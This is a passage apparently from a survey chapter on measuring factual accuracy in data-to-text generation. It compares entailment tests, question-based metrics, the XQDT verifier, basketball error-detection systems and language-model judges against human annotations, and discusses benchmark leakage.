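2. To find omissions, it asks whether the generated text entails each record's sentence, one at a time. Every failure is a missing record.

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three answers. In one example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

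| If this is true | does this follow? | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Expressed |
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omitted |
| Both records | The text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Something added |

All three results are right, but in the last row the model rated contradiction most likely even though the claim about children is only unsupported, since nothing in the data rules them out. The mistake doesn't change the result because the test treats "neutral" and "contradiction" alike, but it means an evaluator can't rely on these probabilities to separate contradicted statements from unsupported ones.

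The check for additions also gives one verdict on the whole text, without locating the added words. Of the two checks, only this one suits a basketball report, but Dušek and Kasner did not try the method on texts that long.

### How often the two-way test is right

Crowd workers had rated 2,230 system outputs from WebNLG from 1 to 3 for how well they matched the data. Dušek and Kasner counted an average rating of 2.5 or more as correct, and their test agreed with this label on 77.5% of the texts. Agreement was nearly as high, at 76.8%, when the test used only the general template.

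Some of the disagreement came from the workers' mistakes. In the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2020), the researchers re-examined 100 texts on which the workers and the test differed. The workers were right on 51 and the test on 42. The other seven were unclear, or both were wrong. If those shares hold for all the disagreements, the test's accuracy rises to about 87% (0.775 + 0.42 × 0.225). This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the test was right whenever it agreed with the workers.

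Poor templates contributed to 22 of the 100 disagreements. For a literary work called Aenir, the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", which the model did not classify as entailing that Aenir "is written in english". The format of a value caused seven disagreements. For example, the data called one character "Asterix (comicsCharacter)", and the test reported an omission because the text left out the part in brackets. Another 14 cases involved clumsy or badly organised texts. Workers tended to mark these down even when they were accurate, while the test tended to accept them.

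For the restaurant data, the researchers had small sets of texts with expert labels. The test classified 97.8% of 400 outputs from the TGen system correctly, compared with 99.5% for the handwritten script. Few of these outputs contained errors, so the detection figures are more informative than overall accuracy. The test found 94.7% of the faulty texts, and 83.7% of the texts it flagged were faulty. On 200 human-written descriptions, whose wording varies more, the test was only 70.0% accurate, compared with 88.5% for the script.

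Some apparent mistakes on restaurants are disagreements about which inferences are acceptable. One text called a restaurant "adult only" because the data listed it as not family-friendly. The script accepted this, as users of the dataset generally do, but the entailment model flagged it as an addition. Strictly, a restaurant can be unsuitable for families and still admit children.

### Classifiers that read the whole table

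Other researchers skip the templates and train a classifier to read a table and a sentence together. Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) tested the reliability of one of these table entailment classifiers in *R2D2*. They took human-written answers to questions about Wikipedia-style tables from the FeTaQA dataset and made a false version of most of them by replacing one name or other entity. For example, an answer that listed Puzur-Ashur II as the successor of the Assyrian king Sargon might name Erishum I instead.

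The classifier accepted about 86% of the original answers and about 36% of the false ones. The 36% could be slightly too high, because some replacements may have left the sentence true. When Nan and colleagues mixed true and false answers, the share it accepted fell steadily as the proportion of false answers rose, and was 61% when half were false. A classifier with error rates this high is unreliable for a single sentence but can still rank systems, provided it makes the same mistakes at the same rate on each system's texts.

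That condition fails when the kind of error changes. The test's errors were all replaced entities, whereas real systems also get relations and calculations wrong. The next table compares the classifier with human judges on output from T5, an ordinary fine-tuned model. People judged 200 examples per dataset.

| Dataset | Sentences the classifier accepted | Sentences people judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
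| FeTaQA | 74.8% | 61.3% |
| ToTTo | 90.3% | 81.0% |
| LogicNLG | 84.1% | 40.7% |

The sentences in LogicNLG, Chen and colleagues' dataset, involve counting, comparing and ranking, like the claims about Canada's medals. Even if the classifier accepted every faithful sentence there, it must also have accepted at least 73% of the unfaithful ones ((84.1 − 40.7) / (100 − 40.7)). Judged by the classifier alone, T5 would seem more faithful on LogicNLG than on FeTaQA, but people found it much less faithful on LogicNLG.

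### Asking questions about the text and the data

A developer can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict on a sentence which part is wrong. In *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) broke the comparison into questions. One model writes questions about the generated text, and another tries to answer them from the data alone. If it can't, the text probably contains something unsupported. The program then does the reverse, writing questions about the data and trying to answer them from the text. Questions it can't answer point to omissions.

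In one example, the data list James Craig Watson as the discoverer of the asteroid 101 Helena and peritonitis as his cause of death. In a garbled output, Watson discovered a "james patson" and died in California. This output led to the question "Where did james patson die?", which had no answer in the data, so it scored 0. A correct output led to the question "Who discovered 101 helena?", and the answer from the data matched.

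Existing question-answering models accepted only text as input, and writing questions by hand for every kind of table would have been too expensive. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore used a text-only model to generate questions and answers from the reference texts, then paired them with the matching data to train models that accept data as input. They also scored answers by similarity in meaning instead of exact wording, so that "French" could match "France".

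On WebNLG, the scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, the correlation was only 0.18, compared with about 0.1 for PARENT and BLEU. The lower correlations may be partly because WikiBio's tables are larger and more varied. The training method may also have contributed, because a question about a fact found only in the reference, such as Michael Dahlquist's band, would train the model to give an answer that isn't in its data.

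*FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) addresses the narrower problem of whether a text expresses a given triple. Its model scores every triple in the input, so it measures content recall. It cannot measure content precision because it does not check for statements beyond the input. Adding "family-friendly" to a description of the four facts about the Copper Kettle would not lower the score.

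### XQDT's four labels

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained language models to list the mismatches between a text and its triples. The resulting verifier gives every unit one of four labels:

- **Correct**: the text expresses the triple accurately.
- **Incorrect**: the text expresses the triple with one of its three elements wrong, or with the subject and object swapped.
- **Omitted**: the text does not mention the triple, or gets at least two of its elements wrong.
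- **Extra**: the text contains a fact that has no matching triple.

Under these rules, if the data make Paris the capital of France and the text makes Berlin the capital of Germany, the triple counts as omitted, not incorrect. A program then calculates two scores from the labels:

content precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

content recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

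Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) had used similar ratios in *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, but they had ChatGPT count the facts. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues' main example has five triples about Marie Curie and a two-sentence biography.

| Unit | In the biography | Label |
|---|---|---|
| birth place: Warsaw | Born in Krakow | Incorrect |
| birth year: 1867 | Born in 1867 | Correct |
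| field: radioactivity | Researched radioactivity | Correct |
| discovered: radium | Discovered radium | Correct |
| death year: 1934 | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| (not in the data) | Moved to Paris | Extra |
| (not in the data) | Her husband was Pierre Curie | Extra |

Precision is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.50, and recall is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 0.60. F1 is 0.55.

Both extras are true and Krakow is false, but each lowers precision by the same amount because XQDT checks only whether a fact is in the data. Precision also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the text, since the data determine the number of triples but not the number of extras. An evaluator who counted Pierre's part in discovering radium as a separate fact would find three extras, and precision would fall to 3/7, or 0.43.

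### Learning from altered pairs

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier without needing people to label errors. They took matching pairs from WebNLG and the cleaned restaurant data and altered them in ways that determined the correct labels.

| Label | Alteration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra | Delete a triple but keep the text, or join two texts and keep the data for one | The text mentions that almonds belong to the order Rosales, and the researchers delete that triple |
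| Omitted | Add a related triple that the text does not express | The data for the coffee shop Clowns gain a triple stating that Strada is not family-friendly |
| Incorrect | Change one element of a triple, or swap its subject and object | Instead of Wildwood having a high price range, "high" has the price range "Wildwood" |

Most of these alterations change the data and leave the human-written text unchanged, whereas a real system makes its mistakes in the text. A verifier could also detect some alterations without reading the text, by learning that "high" cannot have a price range or that a triple about Strada looks out of place among facts about Clowns. The researchers tried to prevent such shortcuts by choosing related triples and shuffling their order, but these two examples, which they present as representative, still allow shortcuts.

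In a manual check of 180 examples, the intended error was real and correctly labeled in 93.9%, but 14.4% of the examples also contained another, unlabeled mismatch.

### Why GPT-5.1 scored 18% on additions

The researchers fine-tuned models with 0.27 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on set-aside altered WebNLG pairs. They compared these models with much larger ones given only a prompt with the label definitions and a few examples. The table gives the F1 scores for detecting each type of error. A predicted extra counted as correct only if its subject, predicate and object exactly matched the triple the researchers had removed. Similarity scoring instead gives partial credit to triples that are close in meaning.

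| Model | Extra, exact match | Extra, similarity | Omitted, exact match | Incorrect, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 16.8% | 70.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 18.0% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 79.2% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 82.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 95.6% |

The best fine-tuned verifier seems to beat GPT-5.1 on additions by 82% to 18%, but most of that gap comes from vocabulary. A model can copy an omitted or incorrect triple from the data, but it has to write an added triple itself, and it gets no credit for "serves city" if WebNLG uses "city served". The fine-tuned models had learned WebNLG's wording from thousands of its triples. With similarity scoring, GPT-5.1 had a detection recall of 85% and a detection precision of 64%, so it found most of the additions but also reported false ones.

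A transfer test supports this explanation. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on WebNLG and tested it on altered restaurant data. Its exact-match F1 for additions was 27.7%, below GPT-5.1's 35.7%. Its similarity F1 was 80.7%, against 72.8% for GPT-5.1, so the trained verifier was still better at finding additions, but its lead was about eight points rather than 64.

### How well XQDT agrees with people

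Results on the altered pairs measure only how well a verifier finds errors like those it trained on. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the verifier's judgements with human ones on real system outputs. The next table shows these results beside the synthetic ones for Qwen3-8B, the verifier they chose for later experiments. "Entailment" is the two-way test of Dušek and Kasner, and a dash means the method was not included in that comparison.

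| Test | Entailment | GPT-5.1, prompted | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extras in altered WebNLG pairs, exact match (F1) | – | 18.0% | 79.2% |
| Human scores for content precision on WebNLG texts (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| WebNLG 2020 ratings related to precision, single texts (correlation) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Errors in KELM texts (F1) | – | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Restaurant texts with added content (F1) | 31.8% | – | 23.3% |

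The verifier has a clear lead in only one of the four human comparisons, and that lead depends on which verifier is used. Qwen3-14B did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the altered pairs, but its correlation with the human precision scores was 0.60, lower than both Qwen3-8B's 0.89 and the correlation for the 2020 entailment test. A high score on synthetic errors is therefore a poor reason to choose one verifier over another.

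The restaurant result is weak evidence for or against any method, because the crowd workers who marked which texts contained added content hardly agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, as with kappa. The entailment test also benefited from handwritten templates for the few restaurant attributes.

KELM, the most realistic test, is a collection of about 18 million sentences that a language model wrote from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Nobody has checked them all. The three researchers looked for errors in 60 examples by correcting the lists that four Qwen verifiers had produced and adding the errors those had missed. This may favour the verifiers, since people who start from a list tend to notice what is on it. Even so, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.1 performed about equally well. GPT-5.1 found more of the errors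 (86.5% against 74.1%), and Qwen3-8B raised fewer false alarms (a detection precision of 69.4% against 63.8%). With only 60 examples, the margin of error on each F1 score is about ±10 points.

False alarms made up 74% of Qwen3-8B's mistakes on KELM. The Qwen verifiers had trained on texts that stay close to the wording of their data, and they tended to flag looser paraphrases. One flagged "Rosewood is located in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales" because the data used the phrase "located in the administrative territorial entity". The errors they missed were often subtle. For example, the verifier failed to flag a text that described the writer Max Frisch as only nominated for the Heinrich Heine Prize, when the data listed him as having received it.

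Qwen3-8B's F1 score also fell from 80% for inputs with one triple to between 52% and 57% for those with five or six. XQDT has no results for inputs as large as a basketball game's statistics.

### Using the verifier to correct a text

XQDT names each error, so a developer can give the list of errors to another language model and ask for a revision. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues did this for up to three rounds on WebNLG texts that were already good, and the automatic scores barely changed. With one revising model, the PARENT score rose from 65.6 to 65.8.

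One text wrongly put the album *The Quine Tapes* before *Squeeze* and left out its genre. The verifier's first list contained only the missing genre. The revised text still had the albums in the wrong order, and the verifier then listed that error. A second pass can find errors the first one missed, but an empty list does not prove that a text is faithful. As with the restaurant scripts, developers need a different measure to test texts that the verifier has helped to correct.

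## How many of the errors do automatic annotators find?

XQDT did well on errors that its developers had planted, but those results did not predict well how it judged real texts. A fairer test is to have people list the errors in the output of real systems, then compare a detector's flags with that gold-standard list. The sample report about the Grizzlies has 12 listed errors. If a detector raised eight flags and six matched errors on the list, its detection recall would be 50% (6 of 12) and its detection precision 75% (6 of 8).

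If the detector finds a real error that the annotators overlooked, the detection counts as a false alarm, so measured precision is usually a little too low.

### Relation generation

Thomson and Reiter tested relation generation, the measure that extracts facts from a report and looks them up in the game's records, on the 418 errors that annotators had marked in 21 basketball stories. To give the measure a good chance, they combined six trained models and also extracted the weekday of the game and each team's next opponent. They counted a match even when the annotators had corrected one name and the program instead reported several wrong numbers.

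| Category | Listed errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 34% | 57% |
| Name | 105 | 39% | 76% |
| All others | 129 | Cannot report them | – |

These figures imply that the program found about 104 of the 418 errors, or a quarter.

The program missed many errors because the text stated facts in a form that the records lack, such as a half-time score or a "double-double". The text-generating systems misused the latter term almost every time. The program also had no data on earlier games, so it missed a story's false claim that Hassan Whiteside had scored 37 points over two games, when the total was 33.

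Published systems have scored above 90% on relation generation, which measures the share of extracted claims that match the source data. False claims that the extractor misses do not lower this score. If the extractor recovers 80% of the true claims but only 35% of the false ones, reports in which 80% of the claims are true will score 90%.

### The 2021 shared task

To encourage better methods, Thomson and Reiter organised a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. The teams developed their methods using 60 annotated stories, and Thomson and Reiter then scored the methods on 30 new stories, which contained 622 errors. Submissions had to give the position and category of each error.

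Four teams took part:

- Charles-UPF, a team from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used handwritten rules to turn the game data into many simple, true sentences. For each sentence in a story, the program selected the most similar of these, and a language model compared them and marked errors. The team trained the model on artificial errors as well as on the annotated stories.
- Eurecom's program extracted claims such as "18 points", worked out which player each belonged to, and queried the game data. It concentrated on numbers and on words that correspond directly to the data, such as "defeated".
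- The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) wrote separate rules for the beginning, middle and end of a story to find wrong names and words. A classifier predicted what each number measured. This was the only team whose program also consulted the sportswriter's report.
- Laval University's program looked up names and numbers in the data and used a classifier for other errors. In a hybrid version, one person then annotated the story with the program's flags as a guide.

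| Submission | Recall | Precision | Name recall | Number recall | Word recall | Context recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and person | 84.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Charles-UPF | 69.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 51.4% | 0% |
| NIJL | 52.3% | 49.4% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Laval, program only | 50.3% | 33.4% | 59.4% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 0% |
| Eurecom | 8.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 20.5% | 1.4% | 0% |

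Charles-UPF found about twice the share of name and number errors that relation generation had found, though in different stories. Judging by its scores, it caught about 430 of the 622 errors and raised about 139 false alarms. The misses and false alarms partly cancel out, so its total of roughly 569 flags is close to the true number of errors. A developer could therefore use it to estimate how many errors a system makes, but would still have to check each flag.

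NIJL's program found only 36% of the name errors, but 97% of the name errors it flagged were real. That precision may be more useful than higher recall to someone who wants to correct a few errors without checking many false alarms.

No program found any context errors. Charles-UPF's program could not find them because it checked each sentence separately, and a sentence like "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is true on its own. The human annotator in Laval's hybrid system found three-quarters of these errors, but 60% of the system's context flags were false alarms.

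Adding a person raised Laval's recall from 50% to 84% and its precision from 33% to 88%. It isn't clear that the program's hints made the person more accurate, because annotators without hints in the earlier study missed only about 12% of the errors that their two colleagues agreed on. But the hybrid method was much quicker than the full protocol.

### The errors that every program missed

All the programs missed the same 84 errors, or 14% of the list. Thomson and Reiter sorted them by the kind of sentence they appeared in.

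| Kind of sentence | Missed errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield gets the statistics of Eric Gordon |
| Comparison of the teams | 26 | The Nets are "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" |
| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore is "the only other Net to reach double figures" |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 | A player's average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrong description of a duo |

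To check the sentence about McLemore, a program has to confirm that he played for the Nets and reached double figures. It then has to check every other Net's points and confirm that the story has already mentioned all the others who reached double figures.

Word, context and not-checkable errors made up 45% of the missed errors, compared with 30% of the full list. Errors in ordinary numbers made up 8% of the missed errors, compared with 33% of the full list.

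Thomson and Reiter warn that the share of such errors could grow as systems learn to avoid simple ones. If a better system made only a tenth of the 538 errors that at least one program caught, but all of the 84 that none did, it would make 138 errors. The programs together would find 39% of them instead of 86%. The number of errors they caught would fall by 90%, but the total number would fall by only 78%. A detector that worked well on the systems of 2021 may therefore make later systems look more accurate than they are, and its recall needs to be measured again whenever the systems change substantially.

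### Language models as annotators

The teams in the shared task built their programs for basketball, but a general language model can annotate texts on a new subject if someone writes instructions for it. Kasner and colleagues tested six models on the 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football that their crowdworkers had annotated.

Their prompt contains the data, the text and six error categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. It gives an example of each category and some rules for difficult cases, such as accepting rounded temperatures, ignoring subjective phrases like "a lightweight smartphone", and skipping anything doubtful. For each error, the model writes a short reason, quotes the words containing the error and gives the category number.

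In a trial on 84 texts that the researchers had annotated themselves, removing the examples and rules from these instructions cut the overlap between Llama 3.3's marks and the researchers' from an F1 of 0.20 to 0.11. Adding five fully annotated texts to the prompt helped Llama 3.3 but made another model, DeepSeek-R1, worse.

A program then searches the text for the quoted words to locate the error. If the words occur twice, it marks the first occurrence, which may be the wrong one. If the model misquotes them, the search fails. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, point out that models tend to "fix" what they copy, including false statements. If a report wrongly gave the Grizzlies' first half as "59-42" and the model quoted it as "46-52", the correct score, the program would not find the quote in the report.

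Instead of quoting an error, a model can copy out the whole text with tags around the errors, but this takes many more words and still relies on accurate copying. It can also give the positions of an error's first and last characters, but models count characters badly. Semin and colleagues keep the quotation and constrain it as the model writes it. Their method, LogitMatch, lets the model start a quotation anywhere in the text, but then the model must either continue with the words that come next in the text or end the quotation. Every quotation is therefore exact, although it may match more than one place.

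The study compared these methods on names, grammar mistakes, translation errors and an artificial search task. Tagging was the most robust, but quotation was competitive and needed less output. The study did not include data-to-text errors, and better quotation helps only if the model has already recognised the error.

### Agreement between models and crowdworkers

Kasner and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score for overlapping marks. Its "hard" version counts an overlap only if the categories also match, and its "soft" version ignores the categories.

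F1 gives no credit for near misses. If a text wrongly gives a player "five rebounds", one annotator may mark "five" and another "rebounds". They have noticed the same error, but their marks share no characters, so the overlap is zero. The gamma score deals with this by pairing up the two sets of marks in the best possible way and measuring how far apart the paired marks are in position and category. It calls the total distance "disorder" and corrects it for chance:

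gamma = 1 − observed disorder / disorder expected by chance

Identical marks score 1, marks no closer than chance score 0, and marks further apart than chance score below 0.

The table compares each model with the crowdworkers. The football, phone and weather columns give the hard F1.

| Model | Football | Phones | Weather | All, hard F1 | All, soft F1 | All, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
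| o3-mini | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Agreement was highest for football and lowest for phones, where the crowdworkers marked about two errors per text and o3-mini marked 0.7. Much of the gap between hard and soft F1 came from disagreement over related categories. For example, models often labelled a statement contradictory when a crowdworker had labelled it misleading.

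Neither F1 nor gamma properly accounts for texts in which an annotator marks no errors, although these matter to anyone who wants to know how many texts are error-free. The crowdworkers marked no errors in 29% of the texts, o3-mini in 36%, and GPT-4o in only 5%. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would therefore conclude that almost every text contained an error.

The models were far cheaper than people. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about $500 with crowdworkers.

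### What low agreement proves

The low F1 of 0.33 was measured against the crowdworkers' marks, which were not a gold standard, so the researchers themselves checked 216 of the models' marks. Half were on these texts and half on news articles, where the models' task was to mark propaganda techniques. The researchers judged 49.5% of the 216 correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks on the data-to-text task.

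On data-to-text alone, 52 of the models' 108 marks were correct. Another 14 were partly correct, and 13 identified a real problem but had the wrong category, so about three-quarters of the marks led to something worth correcting. Most of the rest were plain mistakes. Some models flagged rounded values despite the instructions, and some reported that the data had no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o occasionally marked a correct passage as an error, with the explanation that the passage agreed with the data.

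These percentages don't measure the models' precision in ordinary use, because the researchers sampled three marks from each category for each model. Rare categories such as "repetitive" therefore counted as much as "contradictory", which the models used far more often.

The models' marks that the researchers judged correct had a hard overlap of only 24% with the crowdworkers' marks, so the models had evidently found many real errors that the crowdworkers had missed or labelled differently.

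Two annotators can be equally good and still disagree. Suppose a set of texts has 20 errors, and each annotator independently finds ten of them but also marks ten correct passages. On average they will have five real errors in common, so if they never mark the same correct passage, their F1 against each other is 5/20, or 0.25. Against a perfect list, each would score 0.50. Low agreement therefore means that at least one annotator is often wrong, or that the guidelines leave room for different readings, but it doesn't show which. The researchers' own annotations had an average F1 of 0.44 on 12 texts, so even specialists who had written the guidelines together often marked different words.

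High agreement with unreliable annotators would be weak evidence that a model's annotations are accurate. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs as Span Annotators* described the models' agreement with people as comparable to that between people. The published version (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) calls it "only moderate" but maintains that models make errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers. The similar error rate is a reason to replace crowdworkers with a cheaper model, but not to trust either's annotations without checking them.

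The study also provides little evidence about recall, because checking a mark can show whether it is right but not how many errors nobody marked. To measure recall, the researchers would have needed a careful list of errors like the one for the basketball stories.

*OpeNLGauge* (2025), which has the same limitation, introduces a measure that uses language models with downloadable weights. Five experts checked the errors it marked in 40 basketball texts. The measure's two versions were more than twice as accurate as an earlier measure, TigerScore, and found over ten times as many real errors. This is a large improvement, but TigerScore found very few.

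### Newer models as judges

Better models now do much of this work. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in texts from 14 systems on five subjects. Three of the researchers also annotated 240 texts from four systems. The table shows how well the two models agreed with each other and how well the three researchers agreed with one another. The columns use different statistics, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

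| Level of comparison | Two models (correlation) | Three people (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average number of errors for each system | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Agreement rises because disagreements about single words partly cancel out over many texts. The large differences between systems also help. On weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 counted 0.8 errors per text for the best system and 16.7 for the worst, a gap that a fairly crude judge could detect.

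The categories varied much more between annotators than the totals did. In the 48 weather forecasts that people also annotated, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as not checkable and seven as misleading, while Gemini marked one as not checkable and 57 as misleading. A developer would conclude that the systems invent facts if they used GPT-5.1, but that they mislead if they used Gemini. People were no more consistent on "misleading", with word-level agreement of 0.02, close to chance.

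GPT-5.1's average error counts correlated with the human averages at between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on the subject. Each correlation covers only four systems and 12 inputs per system, and the researchers chose the inputs partly using GPT-5.1's own marks. The result supports using the model to separate good systems from bad ones, but gives little evidence that it can separate two of similar quality.

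Judges also differ in how closely they match human scores. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed to score about 102,000 short texts for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored 540 texts by hand, without seeing a model's scores, and revised their prompt until the judge DeepSeek V4 Pro matched these scores more closely. They then tried the final prompt with several judges on those 540 texts and on 108 others they had held out. The table gives a weighted kappa, which counts a large difference between two scores much more heavily than a small one.

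| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts | Same score as people, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

The researchers had tuned the prompt for DeepSeek, which was the only judge whose agreement with people fell sharply on new texts. They suspect that the prompt fit the tuning sample too closely. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both kappa measures but was too expensive for the full set, so they chose Kimi K3.

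### How to check a judge

A language model that judges text accurately on one task may not do so on another. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) cites a study in which language models judged simple descriptions of tables accurately, and another in which they agreed with experts only 67% of the time on more complex analyses. It recommends testing a judge in the setting where it will be used.

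Anyone using an automatic judge should first have people who know the subject annotate a sample of the actual texts, before they see the judge's marks. Part of the sample should not be used to write the prompt, as with the 108 texts of Kochelka and colleagues. The user should also check that the judge does not favour one of the conditions being compared, because good overall agreement with the annotators can hide this.

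A sample needs enough errors, as well as enough texts, to measure recall precisely. If a judge finds 80 of 100 listed errors, its recall is 80%, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. If it finds 16 of 20, the margin is about 18 points. Calculating recall separately for each kind of error is also useful, since a judge may find all the wrong numbers but none of the misleading comparisons.

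The user can then correct the judge's results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the correction on two rates from the human-labelled sample. Applied to faulty texts, these are the sensitivity, or share of faulty texts that the judge flags, and the specificity, or share of faultless texts that it accepts. The estimate is:

true share of faulty texts = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

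Suppose a judge flags 15% of a system's texts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The estimated share of texts with errors is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 7%, so more than half the flagged texts probably have no errors. If the specificity is 95%, the estimate rises to 13%, and if it is 85%, the estimate falls to zero. A sample with 100 faultless texts could not rule out a specificity of 85% or 95%. The paper therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval, which most evaluations with language models omit.

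Comparing two systems requires more care, because the judge may be better at finding one system's errors than the other's. Suppose 10% of system A's texts contain errors, all of them wrong numbers, and the judge flags 90% of these texts. Of system B's texts, 20% contain errors, all of them misleading comparisons, and the judge flags only 30% of these. With no false alarms, the judge flags 9% of A's texts and 6% of B's, so the worse system appears better. Correcting both figures with the same sensitivity would not change the order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can favour the worse system with high apparent confidence, and reports such a reversal in real data from a general-knowledge test. The human-labelled sample should therefore include texts from every system in the comparison.

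A judge may also lower its faithfulness score for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched people's scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same one. To investigate, they altered each of 1,000 texts, including descriptions of tables, in 18 ways that should affect only particular qualities. They compared the scores before and after the changes and found that even GPT-4 confused one quality with another.

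Those models are now old, but anyone can repeat the test with a new one. "The Copper Kettle are a cheap Italian restaurant by the river" has a grammar mistake but is faithful to its table, so its faithfulness score should not drop. The score should drop for "The Copper Kettle is a cheap French restaurant by the river", which reads well but gives the wrong cuisine. For a match report, the planted errors should include not only wrong numbers but also false comparisons, false "only other" claims and misplaced players, which every program in the shared task was most likely to miss.

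## How accurately do current models report structured data?

Published test sets are a poor guide to how accurately a current language model reports data. Language models are trained on text from the internet, where WebNLG, ToTTo and the other common datasets have been available for years with the reference texts beside the data. A model's training data may therefore include test items and their human-written answers, a problem researchers call leakage. A high score on a leaked test may reflect memorization as well as skill.

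### Fresh data without reference texts

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided leaked items by collecting new ones. Their tool, Quintd, downloads weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, Wikidata facts and chart data from Our World in Data through public web services. Nobody has written reference texts for data this new, so people or a language model mark the errors in each generated text by comparing it with its input.

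The results in 2024 were poor. In the main one, cited by Song and colleagues, open models with about seven billion parameters made at least one error in 76% to 86% of their texts.

The same researchers gave newer models Quintd's original test inputs, 100 per subject. The table shows the share of texts in which a judge found an error. GPT-5.1 judged both models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Input length is in tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

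| Subject | Average input length | GPT-4.1, any error | GPT-4.1, contradicted fact | Qwen3-32B, any error (GPT-5.1) | Qwen3-32B, any error (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 122 | 11% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 26% | 1% | 47% | 33% |
| Phones | 1,280 | 57% | 1% | 34% | 10% |
| Weather | 3,294 | 49% | 29% | 92% | 97% |
| Charts | 3,742 | 38% | 21% | 61% | 79% |

GPT-4.1 made at least one error in 36% of its texts, averaged over the five subjects. It is much more capable than the models in the 2024 study, but models similar in size to those have improved too. Qwen3-8B made errors in 60% of its texts as judged by GPT-5.1 and 64% as judged by Gemini. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because the judges were different. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, so the newest models probably make fewer errors.

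GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted short inputs. Nearly all its errors on phones, hockey and Wikidata were additions that the data did not support. Contradictions were common only on weather and charts, which have the longest inputs.

The two judges disagreed most about phones. GPT-5.1 found unsupported statements in 29% of Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, and Gemini found them in 3%. A single published error rate for phones would therefore depend almost as much on the judge as on the model.

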